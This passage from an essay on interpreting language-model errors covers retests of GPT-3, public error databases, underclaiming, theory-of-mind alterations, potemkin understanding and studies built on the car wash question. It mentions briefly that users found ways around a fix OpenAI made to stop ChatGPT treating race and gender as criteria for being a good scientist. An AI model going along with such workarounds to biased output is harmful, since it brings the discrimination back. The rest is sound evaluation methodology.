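Statisticians call this effect *regression to the mean*. It can make a worse model look better. If the new model had a 30% chance of passing each prompt, it would still pass about 12 of the 40 earlier failures, even though its score on all 80 prompts would fall from 40 to about 24.

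If an unchanged model had a 50% chance of passing each of the six failed prompts, it would pass three on average, and four or more about 34% of the time. Alexander's four successes are therefore weak evidence of improvement on their own. The 50% is only an illustration, but GPT-3's answers did vary. The 2020 version had also passed two of the four prompts that Alexander's version got right, those about the table and the cigarette, at one of its settings. The grape juice prompt is better evidence of a change, because the 2020 version had failed it all four times.

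To separate improvement from chance, Alexander could have run the old model on the same six prompts again. If it had passed three and the new model four, the difference would have been one prompt. He could also have retested prompts that the old model had passed.

Another problem is that a developer may train a new model on published prompts. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, described a question about a spurious correlation that now got the same sensible answer every time. The post asked whether OpenAI was fixing published failures one at a time. Alexander checked for this by trying a similar example alongside each original prompt, and found no sign that OpenAI had added the answers by hand. This makes simple patching less likely for his prompts, but trying similar examples doesn't address the role of chance or how the failures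 were chosen.

### Can two meaningless percentages be compared?

Davis and Marcus then ran 80 of their original prompts, including those that GPT-3 had passed in 2020, on the newer version. It succeeded on 40 (50%), failed on 32 and gave flawed answers to eight. They compared the 50% with the 45% from 2020 and concluded that the model had improved only slightly, although its answers were less bizarre and its mistakes subtler.

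Some answers had become worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly worked out that if six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven. In 2022, a new version answered five. Alexander's method could not have found this error. However, one wrong answer doesn't show that the new version was worse at arithmetic, since it might have answered "seven" on the next run.

The 45% was meaningless as an estimate of how well GPT-3 reasoned in general, because the prompts did not represent any wider population of cases. Two models can still be compared on the same odd set of prompts, just as two students can be compared on the same odd exam. The result applies only to those prompts, and the tester has to keep the conditions and the marking the same.

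The 2020 figure combines runs with randomness on and off, whereas all the 2022 runs had it on. The first 22 prompts in the two lists are essentially the same, so we can use them to check how much this difference matters.

| Run | Successes on the first 22 prompts |
|---|---|
| 2020, randomness off | 14 of 22 |
| 2020, randomness on | 2 of 21 |
| 2022, randomness on | 8 of 22 |

(One prompt had no run with randomness on in 2020, and the table counts the repeated grape juice prompt once.)

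Depending on which 2020 run we choose, GPT-3 either declined from 14 successes to eight or improved from two to eight. The second comparison is fairer, although the 2020 setting also discouraged the model from repeating itself. That comparison suggests a bigger improvement than the five points Davis and Marcus reported. But these 22 prompts all concern biological or physical reasoning, and the pattern may differ for the rest.

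The samples were also small. Even if every test had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall change would run from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The improvement was therefore probably not enormous, but the data can't show that it was slight.

Marcus and Davis's choice of prompts also affects the comparison, because they had thrown out prompts that one version of GPT-3 handled well. This probably lowered the 2020 model's score more than a later model's. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect by building difficult test sets with the help of 18 different models. Choosing examples that were hard for a strong model lowered scores in general, but it lowered that model's score the most. The 2022 model could therefore have scored a few points higher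 without being any better. Davis and Marcus found a more serious form of this fault in Alexander's retest.

### What the bet would have settled

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus acknowledged that with so little access to GPT-3, he and Davis could develop at best "a pretty good hunch". He did not think much depended on particular prompts. The important question for him was whether the same general kinds of failure kept appearing, and he thought they did. He offered to bet that with unrestricted access to the then unreleased GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day.

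In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned down the bet because he also expected them to find many failures in a day. Finding them would have proved that those failures existed, which neither man doubted. Anyone who tried a few thousand prompts on a model that fails on one in 50 would find dozens of failures. Marcus also wrote that they might find fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" in GPT-4. That rate would have helped show whether the models were improving, but the bet did not require anyone to measure it.

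Alexander made a prediction that does depend on how often models make errors. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and suggested that it might beat a ten-year-old. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. She got 73% right, and GPT-3 got 63%. He tested only one child, and the comparison favoured her because Marcus had chosen questions that were hard for language models.

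Marcus also complained, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, that Alexander had described him as saying that GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Alexander's post now reads "provide evidence" instead. Failures can be evidence for a general claim without proving it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the failures occur and how the tester found them.

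### The public error tracker

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within days. Many posted its mistakes online. In January 2023, Marcus, Davis and several colleagues set up a public database of errors by ChatGPT and other language models, which they announced in *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*.

Anyone could add an error to the site. Contributors had to name the model, describe the mistake briefly, supply a screenshot or the text, and give an email address. They could also add a category, a link and comments. The form had no field for how many times they had tried the prompt or how many other prompts they had tried first, so an entry might record an error that happened every time or one that took 200 attempts to produce.

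The founders wanted the database to correct the impression left by enthusiastic press coverage. They thought few people realised how "pervasive or broad in scope" the errors were. Such a database can show that errors are broad in scope, because one verified entry is enough to establish a new kind of error, but it can't show that they are pervasive, because with a million users even a low error rate produces plenty of errors to collect.

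The database contained no successes. The founders responded to this objection by saying that another site, ShareGPT, already collected ChatGPT conversations of all kinds. But people chose which conversations to post there too, so combining the two collections would still not have produced a failure rate. That would have required a random sample of conversations, which only OpenAI could draw.

The founders also wrote that "no single example can suffice", mainly because ChatGPT's training data was secret. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a correct answer came from general ability or from a nearly identical example the model had seen, so they needed to document general tendencies. But collecting more failures doesn't necessarily reveal a tendency. A thousand arithmetic mistakes show that a model can get sums wrong in many ways, but to show that it *tends* to get them wrong, we would also need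 to know how many it got right.

The collections cited research that established a tendency. Razeghi and colleagues found that language models solved arithmetic problems more accurately when the numbers were common in the training data, such as 24, than when they were less common, such as 23. The researchers supported this comparative claim by measuring accuracy on both kinds of number.

Borji's *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) sorted examples, many of them from Twitter, into 11 categories that included reasoning, factual errors and bias. Some of the failures no longer appeared in the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 30 January 2023, a week before Borji first posted the paper. *Failure archive for ChatGPT and similar models* (giuven95, 2023), on the code-sharing site GitHub, collected errors by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot and noted that some could not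 be reproduced.

As with Google's AI Overviews, a failure that nobody can reproduce may still have happened. An archive that records the date, the model version and the number of attempts makes it easier to tell whether an error was later corrected, occurred by chance or was faked. OpenAI corrected some errors quickly. After users showed ChatGPT treating race and gender as criteria for being a good scientist, it changed ChatGPT to reject the idea, though people soon found ways around the correction.

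### When old failures stand in for new models

People can keep citing a language model's errors long after the model has been replaced. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers often made language models look weaker than they were by citing failures of older systems as if they applied to the best current ones.

Bowman's main example was a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who tested models on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They used a simple program to add distracting text to the passages, which fooled many of the best models of the time but not people. Bowman compared the strongest of those models with two later ones. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones.

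| Passages | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First altered set | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second altered set | 50 | 72 | 77 |

On both altered sets, the gap between the model's score and 100 roughly halved in two years. Yet a prize-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 study to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Bowman objected that nobody could assume the newer systems failed in the same way or to the same extent. But XLNet still lost 20 points on the first altered set and 12 on the second, so someone writing in 2020 could have used up-to-date figures to make a weaker version of the criticism.

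This can happen even when researchers cite old work with care, because careful analysis takes time. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT. A reader who compared these papers with the latest announcements would have been comparing the weaknesses of old models with the strengths of new ones. On one test of common sense, for example, BERT did slightly worse than random guessing, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

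Bowman also objected to scores on *adversarial test sets*, which people build by choosing questions that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 9,900 of 10,000 questions correctly, and someone makes a test out of the other 100. If its answers don't change, the model will score 0% on the test, despite being right on 99% of the original questions. Another model with the same overall accuracy but unrelated mistakes would score about 99%. Bowman pointed out that even a careful person could score 0% on a test built this way, because people disagree about the correct answers to some questions.

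He therefore called absolute scores on these tests meaningless as measures of ability. Marcus and Davis had said much the same of their own totals. Comparisons between models on such a test can also be unreliable. Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of models could change with the model used to choose the questions. Their filtering method also tended to select questions that human annotators disagreed on, so a model's rank could depend on the most disputed answers.

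Bowman accepted that companies and the media exaggerate what language models can do, and he did not want researchers to stop reporting failures. But he worried that critics would lose credibility if they exaggerated the models' weaknesses. A company that finds a system useful has little reason to believe critics who say it doesn't work, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased.

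### How to use a list of errors

A collection of errors is a good place to find kinds of failure that researchers have overlooked. Marcus and Davis had been looking for weaknesses in language models for three years and had considered simple arithmetic, but they had not thought to check whether the models could count. ChatGPT's mistakes then showed that it couldn't count reliably even up to four. A large group of people trying whatever interests them will test more kinds of tasks than two experts, and one verified example is enough to show that a kind of failure exists.

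The examples can also suggest hypotheses to test with new runs. Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because similar phrases often follow stories in which someone can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway. If they were right, removing the blocked nose from the story should make the deaths less common, while replacing the grape juice with water should make little difference. A researcher could run each version 100 times and compare the rates.

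Marcus and Davis likewise invited researchers to reuse their prompts when developing a proper benchmark. The researchers would first need to define the abilities they wanted to measure, then write new prompts for each without checking which ones a model fails. They should decide in advance how to mark the answers, and keep some prompts private so that developers can't train on them. When a new model appears, they should run every prompt several times on both the old model and the new one. If they keep the prompts that the old model passed, such as the one about the frogs, they can also see what has got worse.

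## Can one failure show that a model does not understand?

One wrong answer can show that a model does not follow a rule every time. To conclude that the model lacks the rule, we also have to rule out a slip and explain the answers it got right. Marcus and Davis did little of either when they concluded from GPT-3's failures that it had learned only correlations between words. The psychologist Tomer Ullman later gave a more careful argument for taking a few failures seriously.

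Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argued that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates". He imagines a machine that correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. It has answered more than 99% of the questions correctly, yet the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learned to multiply. We can set out the argument in four steps:

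1. To understand multiplication is to have a general rule for it.
2. Anyone who has a general rule can still apply it after changes that make no difference to the rule.
3. The machine failed after such a change.
4. Therefore the machine does not understand multiplication.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

### Why one failure can outweigh a hundred successes

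Suppose the machine is either a memoriser, which stores the times tables and nothing else, or a calculator, which applies the rule for multiplication but gets 5% of long multiplications wrong. Both would get the 100 easy products right, so those answers don't help us tell them apart. But the memoriser will almost certainly get 213 × 261 wrong, while the calculator has only a 5% chance of error. If we had thought the two equally likely, one wrong answer should raise the probability that the machine is a memoriser from 50% to about 95%.

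This result depends on the 5% error rate. Someone who understands multiplication might get 213 × 261 wrong 60% of the time when working in her head. If the calculator were that unreliable, the same wrong answer would raise the probability of a memoriser to only about 63%. Testing more products helps if slips are rare. A calculator with a 5% error rate has about one chance in 33,000 of failing at least four of five long products, but one with a 60% error rate has about one chance in three.

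An argument from one failure therefore relies on an assumption about how often someone who knows the rule would fail. The argument is strongest when the altered question is no harder than the original, but 213 × 261 is harder.

### A label that should not fool anyone

Ullman's real examples come closer to meeting this condition. They concern *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Psychologists test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. A child who follows the story should expect Sam to believe the bag contains chocolate.

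Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 solved such tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman altered small details of the stories in ways that should have changed the answer. He then looked at the probability the model gave to each word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" | Probability of "popcorn" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% |
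| The bag is transparent | 95% | 0% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 0% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and Sam believes her | 97% | 2% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 10% |

"Chocolate" is the right answer only in the first row. If Sam can't read and can't see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe it contains either chocolate or popcorn, so that version is a weaker test than the others. In the remaining three versions, she should know that the bag contains popcorn.

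If the model chose words in proportion to their probabilities, it would write "chocolate" in about 95 of 100 repeats of the transparent-bag prompt, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the error.

The wording of the question made a difference, though. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating", the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman at first reported a failure here too, but later found that an extra space in his prompt had made "chocolate" the more likely word, at 53%. A model whose answer depends on an extra space isn't reliably applying a rule about beliefs, but anyone who had published only that answer would have been reporting the effect of a typo.

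Ullman also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark then moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and later both return. When asked where *Mark* thinks the cat is, the model gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman suggests that the model may have seen many such stories in training and learned that people look in the wrong place.

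He describes eight variations on two of Kosinski's 40 tasks and mentions trying others he doesn't list, so we can't calculate how often such changes make the model fail.

### People who know a rule also make mistakes

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that anyone who knows a rule can apply it after trivial changes to the problem, because people often can't. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what someone knows, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines should make the same distinction.

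An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats without support. This suggests that they expect objects to fall, and that they drop toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

Some failures do come from missing knowledge. Someone who has never learned Mandarin won't understand it, however rested and attentive she is. To find out whether a failure is of this kind, we can remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Researchers who thought that chimpanzees might fail to speak only because of their vocal tracts taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. He still did not learn its grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than his silence would have been.

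Obstacles specific to language models can also make them fail tests of abilities they have. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge. They use *auxiliary oversight* to mean the mistake of assuming that a failed test always shows a lack of the ability it was meant to measure.

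In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions and training, but the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Limits on computation can also cause errors. One experimental model had to choose whether "jars" or "glow sticks" were too big in a sentence about making lamps. It ranked the wrong answer higher when it had only a few steps of internal computation, but ranked the right one higher when it had more.

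A defender can abuse this idea by naming a new obstacle after every failure. Kosinski suggests that GPT-3.5 may have failed on transparent containers because it did not understand transparency. A tester could check this by asking the model what someone looking at a transparent bag would see. But trouble with transparency can't explain the model's wrong answer when Sam wrote the label herself. If no failure could count against a claim of competence, the claim would be as empty as the shop's promise that its bot is always right "when customers ask clearly". Defenders should name the obstacle, remove it and show that the failure disappears.

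### Sixteen right answers to solve one task

Kosinski objected to Ullman's reliance on examples. He compared tasks that a model can't solve to white swans and tasks it can solve to black ones. A few white swans don't prove that there are no black swans, and they don't show how many there are of each colour.

Kosinski's objection is a good reply to someone who says that the model can't solve any false-belief tasks. But Ullman was disputing the claim that the model had a general ability, and every simple task it can't solve counts against that claim. The objection is stronger on how general the failures were, because eight examples can't establish that.

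Kosinski also made his own test harder after criticism. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) describes 40 tasks with eight stories each. In one of the eight, a character has a false belief. In three others, a small change makes the belief true. For example, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label. The remaining four are the same stories with the contents and the label swapped, or the cat moved in the opposite direction.

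After each story, the model completes one sentence about what is true and another about what the character believes. The model solves a task only if all 16 completions are correct. A model that always attributes a false belief to the character will fail the true-belief stories, and one that picks between two words at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of solving a task.

The version of GPT-3.5 that Ullman tested solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% after he added the true-belief stories. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. Six-year-olds score about 75% in studies that usually score less strictly. Ullman's few examples therefore pointed to a widespread weakness in GPT-3.5, but only the larger test could show how widespread it was and that GPT-4 was much less affected.

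Like pass^k, this strict scoring makes small differences look large. If errors are independent, a model that gets each completion right 90% of the time will solve about 19% of the tasks, and one that gets 98% right will solve about 72%. Scores of 20% and 75% could therefore come from models whose accuracy on a single completion differs by about eight percentage points.

A model must get all 16 completions right to pass the task, so one that misses a single completion fails just like one that misses all 16. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand false beliefs. If a model does pass, that is good evidence that it isn't relying on simple shortcuts.

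Ullman did not build such a test himself because he worried that a developer could train a model on a large published set of altered stories until it passed, and that nobody would then know what the model had learned.

### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

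Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such failures *potemkins*, after the fake Potemkin villages. They start from the idea that short exams work for people because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, out of countless possible ones. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs only a few questions to detect the mistake.

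To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if she has the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if:

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every question *x* in the keystone, but *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*\*(*x*) for some other *x*

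An exam that works for people will also work for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this condition does not hold when a model has potemkin understanding, because the model can then pass the exam without having the concept.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The paper then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could also use it.

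| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes or stops being an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of figures differ for the yes-or-no task because the researchers doubled its error rate, so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. A score of 0.55 therefore means the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time, not 55%, which would be worse than guessing.

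Under this definition, one wrong answer is enough to show that a model's interpretation is incorrect. But the definition assumes that whoever answers has a single, fixed interpretation, so it doesn't allow for careless mistakes. A poet who knows what a sonnet is but miscounts a syllable would count as having potemkin understanding if we took her answers at face value.

We can't tell how much of the 28% or 40% is a failure of understanding without the error rate of people who also defined the concepts correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think such people would not make, but don't report a human error rate. The definition tests do show that these models often failed to apply concepts they had explained correctly. All seven models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

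### Should you walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026, people on social media began sharing a question that many chatbots got wrong. Someone wants to wash her car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and she asks whether to walk or drive. She has to drive, because the car must be there.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once, then ten more times. The first time, 11 of the 53 models answered correctly. In the ten later runs, five models were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and 15 gave a mix of right and wrong answers. Wunderlich works for Opper, which sells access to AI models and tools for improving their answers, so the company had a commercial interest in showing that models are unreliable.

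Some models' results changed when the question was repeated. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single run but wrong on all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. By the same logic as the rule of three, even the five models that answered correctly all ten times could be wrong up to about 26% of the time.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose to drive. Nobody would conclude that the other 2,850 don't know that a car has to be at a car wash to get washed. They probably answered quickly and focused on the short distance. We need a reason to treat the same mistake by a model differently, such as the model repeating it when it has time to think or when the question changes slightly.

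Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested whether different instructions could help Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer a question it got wrong in all 20 runs without them. When the instructions made it describe the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. The model seems to have had competence that it did not show when given only the question.

However, the improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs when it received only instructions of this kind. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts, it answered correctly in none of 20 runs with the first prompt and six of 20 with the second.

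### When the right answer is also misleading

A model may answer "drive" because the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to answer "drive" whenever the choice is between walking and driving. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by removing the reason to drive. A customer going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. If the model still answers "drive", its original answer wasn't based on the need for the car.

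They built 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. They asked each question seven times and counted how often a model chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

| Who answered | Chose it when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
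| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Some of Claude Opus 4.6's correct answers came from caution that it also applied where there was no need. The paired questions show this because the demanding option is necessary in only one question of each pair. Someone who used only the questions where it was necessary would conclude that the model had mastered this kind of reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two situations better than Claude did, and about as well as the human raters. The comparison favours the raters, because Li and colleagues used the raters' answers to decide which questions to keep.

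Questions like the one about the car wash remained difficult. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models together chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type of constraint. The average model chose to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

### Can a model partly understand?

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download, so they could read the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". For comparison, they varied the distance to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is nearby.

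A model that strictly followed the rule that the car must be at the car wash would prefer driving equally strongly at every distance. None of the seven models did this. Their preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as their preference for walking to the coffee shop. The need for the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, but in six of the models this wasn't enough to outweigh a short distance. Those six switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres.

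Each of these six models fails when the car wash is 50 metres away and succeeds when it is ten kilometres away. A tester who tries only one of those distances won't learn that the model takes some account of the car but gives too much weight to the distance. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose to drive at every distance, but only because it had a weak preference for walking anywhere. In Wunderlich's test, which required written reasoning, it was right in only one of ten runs.

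These results cast doubt on the first premise of Ullman's argument, that understanding means having a general rule. If that premise is right, none of the seven models understood the question, but if understanding can come in degrees, they understood it to some extent, because the need for the car affected their answers. People disagree about which definition is better, and another wrong answer won't settle that. Under either definition, we can measure how much the relevant fact changes a model's answers.

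### Do models lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible and include numbers that invite a calculation. For example, one might ask for a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, but it pointed out the problem and declined to continue in only 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 8.8%.

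The researchers repeatedly rewrote the questions to make a strong model fail and kept those that did, so these rates do not apply to everyday questions.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took cases in which four of the models had complied with an impossible request and asked about the underlying fact without the story. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. They concluded that the models mostly have the knowledge but don't use it when a question directs attention elsewhere.

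The evidence for this is narrow because Wu and colleagues retested only cases in which the model had noticed the problem and complied anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, these made up 16.1% of all questions. In another 59.7%, it carried out the task without mentioning any problem, and the retest doesn't show whether it had the knowledge in those cases. Wu and colleagues also don't report asking the original questions a second time, so some of the improvement may be due to chance, as in Alexander's retest of GPT-3's failures.

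### Does failing an easy question predict failing a hard one?

A teacher who sees a student fail at counting can reasonably expect the student to fail at calculus. People usually learn the easier skill first and need it for the harder one. The same inference is risky for a language model, because questions that are easy for people may not be easy for the model. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) studies how people judge what AI systems can do.

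In *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), GPT-4o got none of the questions like the one about the car wash right, but it got 87% right on rapid growth, a subject many people find counterintuitive. Claude Opus 4.6 got every question right in five of the 20 categories and only 40% right in two others. Each category has just five questions, and Tang did not formally test people on the questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how uneven the models are.

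The result on one easy question is also weak evidence of which model is stronger overall. In Wunderlich's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right in all ten runs, while the far more capable GPT-5.2 was wrong in all ten. A large set of easy questions is more informative. Wu and colleagues found that the models with the best general reasoning tended to avoid the most traps, although even the best failed on many.

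A model's failure on an easy question is better evidence about questions of the same form than about its other abilities. Six of the models that Li and colleagues studied nearly always repeated the car wash mistake when asked about filling a car's tank at a nearby petrol station or replacing a flat tyre at a nearby shop. Across all three situations, they answered only nine of 108 prompts correctly. Someone who sees a model fail on the car wash has reason to suspect that it will fail on other errands that require the car, but she has learned much less about its ability to write software or prove theorems.

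The invariant subspace proof shows how far AI has advanced on problems that are hard for people. None of these tests included the internal model that found the proof, so we don't know how it would answer the car wash question. The tests also left out newer public models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better. If one of these models did recommend walking, that mistake would not cast doubt on a proof that mathematicians and a computer had checked.

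### What errors can reveal about understanding

Errors are most useful for discovering how a model produces its answers. If a model has memorised a multiplication table, it should fail on almost everything outside the table. If it has a general method but sometimes makes mistakes, its errors should be scattered and should become rarer when it has more time or space to work. A tester who records which changes cause errors can tell these two kinds of model apart, even if their overall error rates are the same.

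Both sides of the debate distinguish memorised answers from a general method. Millière and Rathkopf accept that a giant table of memorised sums would not count as competence at addition. But they warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks competence because its method differs from ours. A model with a general method for adding numbers can be competent even if no person adds that way.

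Ullman, who is more sceptical, argues that even if a future model passed every variation of the false-belief tests, we could reasonably deny that it had theory of mind, because we also judge minds by the processes that produce their behaviour. For example, we don't think a recorded message is kind because it tells us to have a nice day. On this view, failures can be strong evidence against understanding, but successes alone can't establish it. Treating the two differently is reasonable when a model may have memorised the answers, but harder to defend when the questions are new and the controls exclude simple shortcuts.

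A critic can support a narrower claim than "the model doesn't understand" without settling this debate. She can ask about the car wash at several distances, add a gift card to one version and a flat tyre to another, and run each prompt many times. If the model keeps recommending walking whenever the trip is short, she can say that it gives too much weight to distance on errands that require a car. That claim explains the model's mistakes at 50 metres and its correct answers at ten kilometres, and lets others predict where it will make mistakes next.
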